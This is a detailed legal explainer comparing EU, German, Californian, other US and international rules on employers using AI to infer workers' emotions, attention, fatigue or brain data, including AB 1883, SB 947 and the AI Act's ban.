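Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive in place. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

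The delay matters because a directive generally can't be enforced by one private party against another until national law implements it. A courier in Berlin can't simply sue a delivery company for breaching Article 7. She can still use the GDPR, and German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but her case is much weaker than it would be under a clear ban.

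On deadline day the Commission urged governments to transpose the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for missing the deadline on a whistle-blower directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law. Months earlier, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) had insisted that the directive's core elements were "not up for renegotiation".

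### Works councils and national rules

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, either by law or through collective agreements. The rules must include safeguards for workers' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to monitoring at work. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a national provision that merely repeats the GDPR does not count as a more specific rule. The case concerned a law in the German state of Hesse and arose from a dispute over live-streaming teachers' lessons. The ruling cast doubt on Germany's main federal provision on employee data, which had very similar wording to the Hesse law.

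German workers have more power through their works councils. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing or using technical equipment "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have long read this to cover any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Software that scores agents' calls clearly qualifies, as does much ordinary office software.

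If the two sides can't agree, the question goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and the committee's decision replaces their agreement. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the works council can ask a court to stop it. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a works council needs an expert when it must assess AI, and the employer generally pays. A works council in a call centre could therefore agree to software that searches transcripts for recurring complaints, provided that the tone analysis stays switched off and nobody who decides on pay sees individual scores.

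This differs from the AI Act's duty to inform workers, and from the consultation rights that most other EU countries give workers' representatives. A French employer must consult its staff committee before introducing monitoring, but the committee usually can't veto it. Italy's rules are closer to Germany's. Since 1970, Italian employers have generally needed a union agreement or a labour inspectorate's permission to install equipment that could monitor workers remotely.

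The German works council's right depends on the employer being able to monitor staff. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request to stop staff using ChatGPT, because they used it through private accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did. A works agreement can't make unlawful monitoring lawful. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation committee's decision that had let an insurer continuously record how its claims handlers worked. The court held that this violated their personality rights, even though the system recorded only behaviour and was meant to show who was overloaded. The Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024 that works agreements must comply fully with the GDPR and that judges can check whether they do.

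Works councils also exist only where employees elect them. Most private-sector employees in Germany don't have one, and small firms seldom do. A worker without one has to rely on the GDPR, which she would usually have to enforce by complaining to a regulator or suing her employer. A works council can bargain before the employer introduces the software, when the design is still fairly easy to change.

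Workers can also bring claims under equality law. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The system recorded absence and did not estimate mood, but a team chat score that marked down people on sick leave could face a similar claim.

### The Quality Jobs Act

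Europe has no general law on algorithmic management outside platform work, although *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (OnLabor, 2026) notes that the technology is spreading from platforms to traditional workplaces. The Commission plans to fill part of this gap with a Quality Jobs Act, and opened a second round of consultation with unions and employers in July 2026. *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (money.ro, 2026) describes the chapter on using AI and algorithms to manage staff as one of the most important, alongside plans on telework and the right to disconnect.

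The European Parliament had asked for something like this in December 2025, under a procedure that requires the Commission to either propose a law or explain why it won't. The requested law would give workers a right to know which systems their employer uses, and would leave decisions on dismissal, pay and discipline to people. It would also ban employers from processing data on workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states, which would extend the platform rule to every workplace and add brain data to it.

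In 2026 the Parliament also voted on psychosocial risks, which are health risks that come from how work is organised, such as an excessive pace. EU law already requires employers to assess all risks to workers' health, but no EU directive deals specifically with psychosocial ones. These risks overlap with algorithmic management because software often sets the pace of work. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, which found that algorithmic performance monitoring is associated with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This doesn't show that the software caused the strain, but it gives employers a reason to check for the risk.

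Unions want binding rules. They argue that workers need a say before an employer introduces a system, and that privacy law was never meant to give them one. Aloisi and De Stefano, both labour lawyers, make the same argument and add that a system can satisfy every data protection rule and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. They want employers to assess risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems, and remain responsible for software they buy from others. They also want employers to bargain with workers rather than brief them shortly before installation, and cite an experiment in three German firms as evidence that consultation helps.

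Employers' organisations, led at EU level by BusinessEurope, generally oppose a new law. They argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and health and safety law already cover these systems, and that another law would cost companies money and slow the adoption of useful tools. They have a point about timing, because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 and nobody has yet seen how well they work. But those duties won't cover software that falls outside the Act's definition of AI. And if the Commission's reading of the ban on emotion recognition is right, the ban wouldn't stop an employer from scoring named workers' messages for resentment.

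Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the new law, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

Roxana Mînzatu, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for jobs, hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December 2026. By 5 December there was no sign that it had, and the Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* page still described consultations with unions and employers. Without a published text, it is not known whether the act will mention mental states, copy the platform ban or keep the biometric limit.

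The Commission would only be adopting a proposal, which the Parliament and national governments would then negotiate. The Platform Work Directive, for example, took almost three years to become law after the Commission proposed it in December 2021. Governments then had two years to transpose it into national law, and 23 of the 27 missed the deadline.

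## How do the United States and other countries treat it?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, and no federal law specifically stops employers from estimating what workers feel. California now has a ban, Assembly Bill 1883. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 along with three other laws on technology at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Workers in most other states depend on laws written to cover lie detectors, medical tests and fingerprint scanners.

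### What California's AB 1883 bans

AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) noted before the signing. It bars employers from using surveillance tools with AI on their employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data. The enacted text defines a surveillance tool as anything, other than a person watching directly, that collects data on employees' activities, communications, biometrics or behaviour. This includes cameras, location trackers and chat archives. The ban applies to private companies, state agencies, cities and public universities.

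The law does not define "emotional state" or require the software to use biometric data, although an Associated Press report, ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), describes it as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data. An early draft covered only AI that analysed "biometric data and physical state", such as facial expressions, tone of voice and heart rate. Lawmakers deleted that definition in April 2026, one of the few changes that made the ban wider. Unlike the AI Act's ban as the European Commission reads it, the enacted law isn't limited to bodily signals.

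The definition of neural data, which barely changed from the April draft, covers measurements of the brain, the spinal cord and the nerves in the rest of the body. A guess about a worker's concentration based on her typing is therefore not neural data. The law bans collection itself, so an employer could break it by recording an EEG with an AI tool without ever calculating a score.

An oddity in the wording could matter in call centres, because the employer must be using the tool "on employees" but the emotional state can be that of any "individual". Software that estimates only a customer's anger may therefore be lawful if the employer isn't using it on the agent. It is less clear whether the employer may then use the customer's anger to grade the agent.

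An exemption for some federal work lets an employer use a prohibited tool when developing aircraft, or products and services for defence, space or national security, but only if a federal law or contract covers the operation and the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with that law or contract. An aircraft maker with a defence contract could not rely on this exemption to score the voices of its customer service staff.

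### The safety clause

Another sentence in the law lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" a tool does not fit the description in the two bans. This sentence can be read in two quite different ways.

On a broad reading, an employer may use any tool to ensure safety, even one that infers emotions or records brain activity. On a narrow reading, the words after "if" also apply to safety tools, so an employer may use such a tool only if it does neither. Barnes & Thornburg takes the narrow reading.

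The bill's history somewhat supports the broad reading. Until July 2026, the clause allowed safety tools "provided that" they did not use AI to make inferences from emotions or neural data. Lawmakers removed that condition, and a court might conclude that they meant to allow safety tools that make such inferences. Courts also usually try to give every clause some effect, and the narrow reading would leave this one with almost none, because a tool that does neither of the banned things is already lawful.

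But legislators often add clauses just to reassure people, and opponents of this bill had said repeatedly that it might outlaw ordinary security cameras. When lawmakers did write real exemptions, for aircraft and defence, they attached conditions. The broad reading would also let employers decide what counts as safety, without a test of necessity like the European Commission's. A court or the state's Labor Commissioner will have to settle the question, which matters most to employers who use fatigue headbands.

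### Who can enforce it

The Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, may investigate, order a temporary halt, issue a citation or sue. Public prosecutors can also sue. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, and a court can add punitive damages and legal costs.

The law does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a call centre scores the voices of 200 agents on each of 20 working days. The maximum penalty is $500 if the whole programme is one violation, $100,000 if each agent counts once, and $2 million if each agent counts once a day. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns employers about the larger totals. An early draft set the penalty at $500 "per employee" for each violation, but lawmakers removed "per employee" in April, so employers can argue for the smaller totals.

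Lawmakers also removed workers' right to sue for damages. One surviving sentence still lets "an employee" recover the penalty, but the law does not explain how. While the bill was before the Senate, the Appropriations Committee's staff pointed out that California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf when an employer breaks the Labor Code. AB 1883 is part of that code, so employees may be able to use this route too, but neither route has been tested.

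If neither does, a worker has to persuade a public official to take up her case. Senate staff estimated that enforcement would cost about $2.5 million a year, in a state where the Labor Commissioner oversees millions of employers and employees. The commissioner can also choose whether to enforce the law, because the final text changed "shall enforce" to "may enforce".

### What lawmakers cut

AB 1883 began as a much broader bill. Its author, Assembly member Isaac Bryan, had introduced a similar bill, AB 1221, in 2025, which would also have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice of new surveillance tools. It stalled in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The 2026 version passed after five rounds of cuts.

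| Date in 2026 | Main changes to AB 1883 |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Removed the biometric definition of emotion recognition and the "per employee" penalty; added a safety clause |
| 18 May | Narrowed a near-total ban on facial recognition to its use for discipline and dismissal; added the aircraft and defence exemption |
| 2 July | Removed the bans on facial recognition, on inferences from gait (the way a person walks), and on inferring protected activity or protected status; limited the bill to tools with AI |
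| 13 August | Removed independent contractors and the private right to sue |
| 21 August | Banned the use of a tool for the two purposes, instead of any tool "capable of" them; made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional |

The change on 21 August helps employers whose meeting software includes an emotion feature that nobody has switched on. Under the earlier wording, using that software on staff might have broken the law even with the feature off.

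The loss of "protected activity" is probably more serious for workers. The phrase covers things they have a legal right to do, such as organising a union or reporting unsafe conditions. The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, had cited Perceptyx, a staff survey company that said it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. As enacted, AB 1883 would cover such an index only if it used AI surveillance to infer emotions. Removing contractors from the bill also excludes many app-based drivers and couriers, although they have the stronger protection in Europe.

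### The arguments over the bill

Supporters argued that the software is invasive and unreliable. The union federation told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that call-centre software used at the insurers MetLife and Humana had prompted agents to sound happy and receptive, and had reported to supervisors which agents received the most prompts. It feared that such tools would misjudge cultural differences in expression and label some people's speech "aggressive". Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that employers could achieve their legitimate aims by other means. It also said that California's consumer privacy law does not cover public employers or most small firms.

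Business groups wanted limits on particular uses instead of a ban. Their examples of legitimate tools included software that detects unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help, or flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They suggested rules on when an employer could use the results against someone. Such rules would protect a driver from dismissal over a bad reading, but the driver would still have to accept the monitoring. The groups also wanted one rule for the whole state, but cities and counties may still give employees stronger protection.

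Counties and cities objected that the definition of a surveillance tool was so broad that it covered key fobs, security cameras and Microsoft Teams. This was a fair criticism of the early drafts, because a camera filming a strike could arguably have identified workers engaged in protected activity. The criticism applies much less to the final law, because key fobs do not estimate workers' moods. Some arguments on both sides were out of date by the final votes. Union letters still praised the ban on gait recognition, and Fresno County still objected to letting employees sue, although lawmakers had already removed both provisions.

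The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 9 on 28 August, and the Assembly approved the Senate's changes by 56 to 8 two days later.

### A human check on dismissals

On the same day, Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, which governs how employers use a score, whether it records behaviour or estimates a mental state. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to "automated decision systems", which include statistical programs as well as AI. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

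The employer must also notify the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision, and name a human contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. If the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor brings a case and shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees because the employer holds nearly all the evidence. But an employer must send the notice only if it relied "primarily" on the software, so one that denies doing so may send nothing, and the employee may never suspect she has a case.

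The review could also be circular, because a manager could check a warning for idle time against the same scanner log that prompted it. Talking to the worker might reveal that the scanner was broken, but SB 947 does not require the manager to do so. A June draft had required an "independent investigation".

That draft would also have banned systems that predict a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions" if the employer meant to use the prediction in decisions about staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final law dropped this ban. It still bars an employer from using software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them, which covers some of what AB 1883 lost on union organising. But California has no general ban on estimating whether an employee intends to resign.

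Pay is another gap in SB 947, which covers discipline and dismissal. An employer could argue that a lost bonus is neither. The same committee analysis describes delivery drivers who lost a bonus because their company's AI cameras penalised them when other cars cut in front of them. SB 947's penalty is $500 per violation, the same as AB 1883's. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) confirms that workers get no private right to sue, and calls the bill the first of its kind in the country.

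#### The bill Newsom vetoed first

McNerney had already got a broader bill, SB 7, through the legislature in 2025. It covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal, and would have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used automated systems. Newsom vetoed it that October. According to HR Dive, he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill might take away a useful way to reward good workers, and expected the state's privacy agency to address some of the problems through regulations.

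The state's Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto and criticised the bill's "sweeping approach" (CalChamber, 2025). In *Veto Request*, Republican senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 regulated low-risk software even where people took part in the decision, and that unions could waive its rules in their contracts while employers without such contracts could not avoid them. The 2026 law addresses some of these objections. It does not require advance notice or cover hiring or contractors, but it keeps the union waiver, provided that the contract protects workers from algorithmic management in another way. The Chamber still opposed it, citing compliance costs and penalties.

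In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a breakthrough. She said there had previously been "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That is close to true for software, but Congress restricted one kind of inference about workers' minds nearly 40 years ago.

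### The lie detector law of 1988

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers deception from these signs of arousal. By the mid-1980s, American employers were giving roughly two million polygraph tests a year, mostly to screen job applicants. In 1983, Congress's research office found little evidence that the tests worked for screening. Honest but nervous people could fail, and when few applicants are dishonest, even a fairly accurate test flags more honest people than dishonest ones.

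Congress responded with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act. Most private employers may not require, request or suggest that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test, use the results of one, or punish anyone for refusing. The act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar device used to give an opinion on whether someone is honest. An employer who used AI to judge from a cashier's voice whether she was lying about missing cash would probably break this law. Using software to rate her empathy would not, because the act covers only judgments about honesty.

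The exceptions are substantial. Federal, state and local government employers are exempt, and the federal government may test some contractors' staff who do security work. Private firms may use polygraphs, but not voice stress analysers, to screen certain security guards and people who would handle controlled drugs. They may also ask an employee to take a polygraph when investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if she had access to the property and they have reasonable grounds to suspect her, but they need additional evidence to dismiss her. SB 947 now applies a similar idea to software scores.

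The 1988 act lets workers sue for reinstatement and lost pay, so it is stronger than AB 1883 in that respect. It shows that a legislature can ban an unreliable inference without perfectly defining the technology. It also shows the limits of banning one inference at a time, since suppliers can sell much the same measurement as a test of stress or engagement.

States can pass stricter laws, and Massachusetts has its own lie detector ban. A job applicant at the pharmacy chain CVS sued under it, alleging that CVS used software to analyse applicants' facial expressions in video interviews and help judge their integrity. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The two sides later settled, so no court decided whether the software counted as a lie detector under the law.

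### Medical tests and face scans

The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations by employers with at least 15 staff. These employers may not give one before making a job offer. Examinations of current employees must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the employer must keep the results confidential. Federal guidance defines a medical examination as a procedure that seeks information about physical or mental impairments or health.

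A test can count as a medical examination even if its supplier describes it as something else. In 2005 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled on a long psychological questionnaire that the rental chain Rent-A-Center used to help choose managers. The company said the questionnaire measured personality traits, but the court held that it was a medical examination because psychologists had designed it partly to reveal mental illness. By that reasoning, software that screens staff for depression would very likely count, while a politeness score probably wouldn't. EEG is harder to classify because clinics use it for diagnosis, while an employer may want only a measure of attention. In December 2024 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned that wearables that perform EEG tests may be carrying out medical examinations, but such guidance does not bind courts and a later administration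 can abandon it.

Illinois regulates the collection of biometric data rather than what AI infers from it. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting these, a company must explain in writing why it is doing so and for how long, and obtain a written release. People can sue without proving harm, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. An employer that negligently scanned 200 workers' faces could therefore owe $200,000. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award, however many times the company scans them.

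The act was written to protect identity, so it is unclear how far it covers emotion software. A program that maps the shape of a face before estimating a mood may be scanning face geometry, but courts have disagreed about whether the data must be able to identify someone. Software that measures only pitch and pace may create no voiceprint. The employer must disclose the scan but can make the written release a condition of the job, so a worker who objects may have to look for another job.

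### Who owns a worker's brain data?

Several states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but most of these laws protect people as consumers. Colorado did so in 2024, and Connecticut followed with an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Both states' laws exclude people acting in an employment context, so a driver who wears the same headband at home and at work could have rights over only the recordings made at home. In 2025, Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law, which deals mainly with companies that sell products to consumers.

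California is the exception. Its consumer privacy law has covered employees since 2023 and has treated neural data as sensitive since 2025. Employees can ask what data their employer holds about them, get a copy, have it corrected or deleted, and limit some uses of sensitive data. But the law covers only for-profit companies that have high revenue or trade heavily in personal data, and employees can sue only over data breaches. AB 1883 adds a ban on collection that also covers small firms and public employers, whose exclusion Oakland Privacy had identified as a gap.

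### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override state law by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to use some federal funding as leverage. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's law would stand unless a court struck it down.

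On the day he signed AB 1883, Newsom criticised Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules on AI, according to ABC News. Trump had announced the day before that technology leaders had agreed to police themselves, but a voluntary accord cannot override state law. Congress could still pass a law that broadly overrides state AI rules, but its effect on AB 1883 would depend on the wording. A law that displaced state rules on building AI models might not affect state rules on how employers treat their staff.

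### UNESCO, Chile, Britain and South Korea

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It warns against using the technology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. The recommendation is not binding, so a worker can't sue her employer under it. Its reliance on consent is also a weakness, for the same reason that European regulators distrust consent at work. Countries may still use it as a model for their own laws.

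Chile has gone further in one respect, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, bought an EEG headset from Emotiv, the company that also sells the MN8 earbuds, and found that it stored his brain data in its cloud. He sued, and Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data it used for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi, holding that research on his data needed its own specific consent. It ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

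Girardi was a customer, so the ruling does not decide what an employer may do. Its reasoning would help a worker whose employer collected brain data for safety and later reused it for research. It would help less if she had consented to every use because she felt unable to refuse.

Britain has no specific ban on emotion recognition at work. It kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. In October 2022 the ICO warned organisations against emotion analysis software. It said the technology "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that it had not seen any that met data protection requirements. In 2023 it warned that neurotechnology could discriminate against people whose brain patterns developers had not considered.

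British call centres still score sentiment despite these warnings. In its best-known order on workplace biometrics, the ICO told Serco Leisure in February 2024 to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, partly because the company had not offered them a real alternative. The ICO could apply the same reasoning to call-centre agents who cannot refuse voice analysis, but there appears to be no public British order against emotion scoring of staff.

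South Korea regulates the introduction of monitoring more directly than it regulates inferences about feelings. Workplaces with at least 30 employees must have a labour-management council, which the employer must consult before installing equipment to monitor workers, though the council has no veto. Neither the law requiring this consultation nor the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bans emotion recognition at work. The AI Basic Act does add duties for "high-impact" AI, including systems that make important judgements about people in areas such as hiring. These duties fall mainly on businesses that develop AI or offer it as a service, so an employer that only buys a scoring tool may escape most of them.

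## Do the bans cover fatigue, attention, stress and text analysis?

The AI Act, the Platform Work Directive and California's AB 1883 all stop some employers from using software to infer how workers feel, but each law covers different tools. The table shows how they apply to six examples. "Allowed" means only that the ban in question doesn't apply. Data protection law or the AI Act's high-risk duties may still restrict the tool.

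The directive protects only people who work through platforms, so its column shows what would happen if a platform used the tool on its workers in a country that has implemented the directive.

| Tool | AI Act ban | Platform Work Directive | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG headband that warns a mine driver of fatigue | Allowed (Commission) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Voice coach that tells a call-centre agent to sound warmer and shows her scores to her supervisor | Forbidden (Commission) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
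| Webcam software that scores an office worker's attention | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Language model that rates mood in staff chat | Allowed (Commission) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Burnout predictor that uses calendar and email metadata | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Delivery app that infers a self-employed courier's stress from how he rides | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed |

Answers marked "Commission" follow the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts. The others are interpretations of the laws' wording, and no answer in the table comes from a court.

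### Which words decide each case

The AI Act's ban doesn't cover the headband because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. The European Commission gives fatigue alerts for professional drivers as an example. The directive's phrase "psychological state" might include fatigue, and the directive also bans inferring a worker's health, with no exception for safety. California's AB 1883 bans employers from using an AI tool to collect "neural data", unless the law's ambiguous safety clause overrides that ban. The headband's maker could also argue that a fixed formula for comparing brain rhythms is not AI, because AB 1883 defines AI as a system that can "infer" how to produce its output.

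The voice coach falls under all three laws because it estimates emotion. Its supplier might argue that it predicts how customers will hear the agent, not what she feels. That argument is weak in Europe because the Commission's interpretation covers software that finds that a person is "showing" an angry attitude. It is also doubtful in California, where unions cited similar call-centre software when they campaigned for the bill.

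An AI coach that shows its results only to the agent could be lawful in Europe as personal training, but AB 1883 has no training exception. Even if lawful there, the coach would probably be a high-risk system, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a smartwatch that monitors mood as emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the results. The call centre would also have to tell the agent about the analysis, but the European Commission (2026) stresses in its transparency guidelines that telling people does not make an unlawful system lawful.

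Whether the AI Act covers the webcam depends on whether attention is an emotion. The directive covers it more clearly, because attention is very likely part of a person's "psychological state". AB 1883 mentions only an "emotional state", which suggests that an attention score is allowed. But lawmakers considering the bill discussed webcams used to measure attention, so a court might interpret the phrase more broadly.

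The Commission says the AI Act's ban doesn't cover mood ratings based on written words, because they don't use biometric data. Its example is software that assesses the tone of an article, which is very different from rating a named worker's messages. National authorities may not all share the Commission's view, since Italy's data protection authority cited the AI Act in its warning about Myndoor's reports to employers. The directive would prohibit tools that rate mood from text because they infer an "emotional state", and would also ban processing private conversations. The result is the same under AB 1883, which covers tools that collect employees' "communications" and isn't limited to biometric data.

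The burnout predictor analyses when people send emails and how many meetings they attend, but not what they say. The Commission names burnout detection as a prohibited use, but only for systems that use biometric data. It describes behavioural biometrics as characteristics of movements, gestures and motor skills, and the time someone sends an email doesn't fit that description. The directive's term "psychological state" would cover burnout. In California, a court would have to decide whether burnout is an "emotional state". Psychologists usually describe it as a mixture of exhaustion, detachment from work and reduced effectiveness, so it is only partly a feeling.

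The delivery app uses the motion sensors in a courier's phone to detect hard braking and swerving. Under the AI Act, the answer depends on whether his riding style is biometric data, whether stress is an emotion, and whether the platform has a real safety reason. Data on how he balances and steers might count as biometric, but data on his speed probably wouldn't. The directive simply forbids inferring his psychological state. AB 1883 protects only employees, so it would not cover him. If the platform employed him, the answer would depend on whether stress is an "emotional state".

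### Biometric data or something else?

Only the AI Act's ban, as the Commission reads it, depends on whether the software uses biometric data. Under that ban, an employer could run the burnout predictor on calendars and emails but could not add heart rates from staff smartwatches, even though the purpose would be the same and the added data might make the predictions more accurate.

An employer would therefore need to know every signal a product uses. A chat tool starts to use biometric data if it also times keystrokes or analyses how staff sound in voice messages. A supplier could add either feature in an update without the employer noticing.

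California distinguishes between sources differently. Neural data is the only kind of data that AB 1883 bans collecting. The bill probably allows a dashboard camera that tracks a mine driver's eyelids, because the camera records no neural data and infers no emotion, but an EEG headband that estimates the same driver's fatigue may be illegal.

That distinction makes sense if the main worry is what someone might later extract from a stored brain recording, but less sense if it is how closely the employer watches the driver. *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* cites the legal scholar Nita Farahany's argument that constant video may be more intrusive than a device that measures only the brain waves linked to fatigue. Her argument is stronger for a headband that deletes the raw signal at once than for one that uploads it.

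### Emotion or physical state?

Attention and mental workload don't fit well into either of the AI Act's two groups, emotions and physical states. Attention is focusing on some things rather than others, and mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task uses. Neither is an emotion in the ordinary sense, since a surgeon can concentrate while calm, frightened or delighted, and a difficult calculation takes effort whether or not the person doing it enjoys it.

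The case for treating attention as an emotion is that the two are hard to separate in practice. Boredom, for example, usually involves struggling to keep one's attention on something. Employers who buy attention scores often also want to know whether staff are interested in their work, and interest is much closer to a feeling than attention is.

The Commission's examples point in both directions:

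- A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to check whether they are looking at forbidden material, because this infers no emotion.
- A university may not use emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention".
- An employer generally may not use AI devices to measure workers' boredom.
- A car may detect that its driver "loses focus", which the European Commission treats as a physical state in its draft guidelines.

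The last example is narrower than it sounds, because the draft explains loss of focus as drowsiness, falling asleep or a sudden health problem and doesn't mention daydreaming. Together, the examples suggest that an employer may record where workers look but may not infer how interested they are. A score for attention alone falls between these two cases.

Mental workload is more likely to fall outside the ban, because the Commission does not treat effort as a feeling in its examples. Suppose software estimates an air traffic controller's workload from her pupils and reassigns some of her aircraft to a colleague when she is overloaded. It does not need to infer whether she is anxious or bored. But if it also labels her "overwhelmed", it is arguably inferring an emotion.

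Suppliers could exploit this uncertainty by changing a label. An EEG index of fatigue can be an index of focus inverted, so a supplier could describe the same reading as high fatigue, low attention or boredom. The ban would not apply if the supplier called it fatigue, might apply if they called it low attention, and would probably apply if they called it boredom.

The wording matters legally because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's instructions and advertising. But the Commission has warned about relabelling emotions as "attitudes", and courts could reasonably apply that warning to these scores and examine how the employer uses a score as well as what it is called.

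Stress is both a bodily reaction and a feeling. The Commission does not directly call it an emotion, but says that employers may not use the medical and safety exceptions to monitor general stress levels. That restriction would be unnecessary if stress were always a physical state like fatigue. Heat and fear can both raise the heart rate. A foundry could probably still use a heart-rate wristband to detect overheating, because that is a physical danger, but using one to rate an accountant's anxiety would fall within the ban.

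### Safety or performance?

Suppose the headband beeps because it detects that a mine driver is drowsy. He stays drowsy for two minutes, so the system alerts his supervisor, who radios him to pull over. Up to this point everyone, including the supervisor, is using the reading to prevent an accident.

The supervisor's screen also counts each driver's alarms. At the end of the month it shows 14 for this driver and two for his colleague, and the supervisor uses these totals to decide who gets a bonus. The mine is now using the same readings to judge performance. Moving the driver to day shifts would be harder to classify, because it could protect him but also cost him his night-shift pay.

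The AI Act's ban would not prevent the supervisor from using the list this way. The European Commission says that an employer who monitors workers' stress or concentration because of a specific danger may not reuse the data to assess performance, but this condition applies only to systems that need the safety exception. A fatigue headband doesn't need it because fatigue is not an emotion. A crane operator whose employer monitors her stress could therefore be better protected against reuse of her data than the mine driver.

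Sosa Navarro identifies a related gap. The Act gives pilots and drivers as examples, but it excludes fatigue from its ban in all jobs, not just those where tiredness is dangerous. An accounting firm could therefore measure its staff's fatigue and use the results in decisions about them without breaking the ban. She warns that this could lead to discrimination if, for example, the firm gave fewer important clients to someone who is tired because of a new baby or a chronic illness.

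Other rules may still deter the mine from using the headband to evaluate workers' performance. Under the AI Act, software that employers use for this purpose is high-risk. An employer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. From December 2027, the mine could therefore become responsible for documenting and testing the headband as a performance tool.

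The GDPR also restricts using data for a new purpose that is incompatible with the original one. *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* lists factors that European regulators have told organisations to consider, including how much the purposes differ, what people would expect, how the change affects them and what safeguards exist. A driver who wore the headband to avoid a crash would hardly expect its data to be used to decide his bonus. The mine would have a strong case for using the alarms to improve rest breaks but a weak one for using them to rank drivers.

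In California, the mine could lose its best defence if it reused the headband's alarms to rank drivers. Even on the broadest reading, AB 1883's safety clause protects only the use of a tool "to ensure safety", and the mine would struggle to show that it was using the headband for that purpose. Without the clause's protection, collecting the neural data would be illegal if the headband uses AI.

### Regulating any inference about the mind

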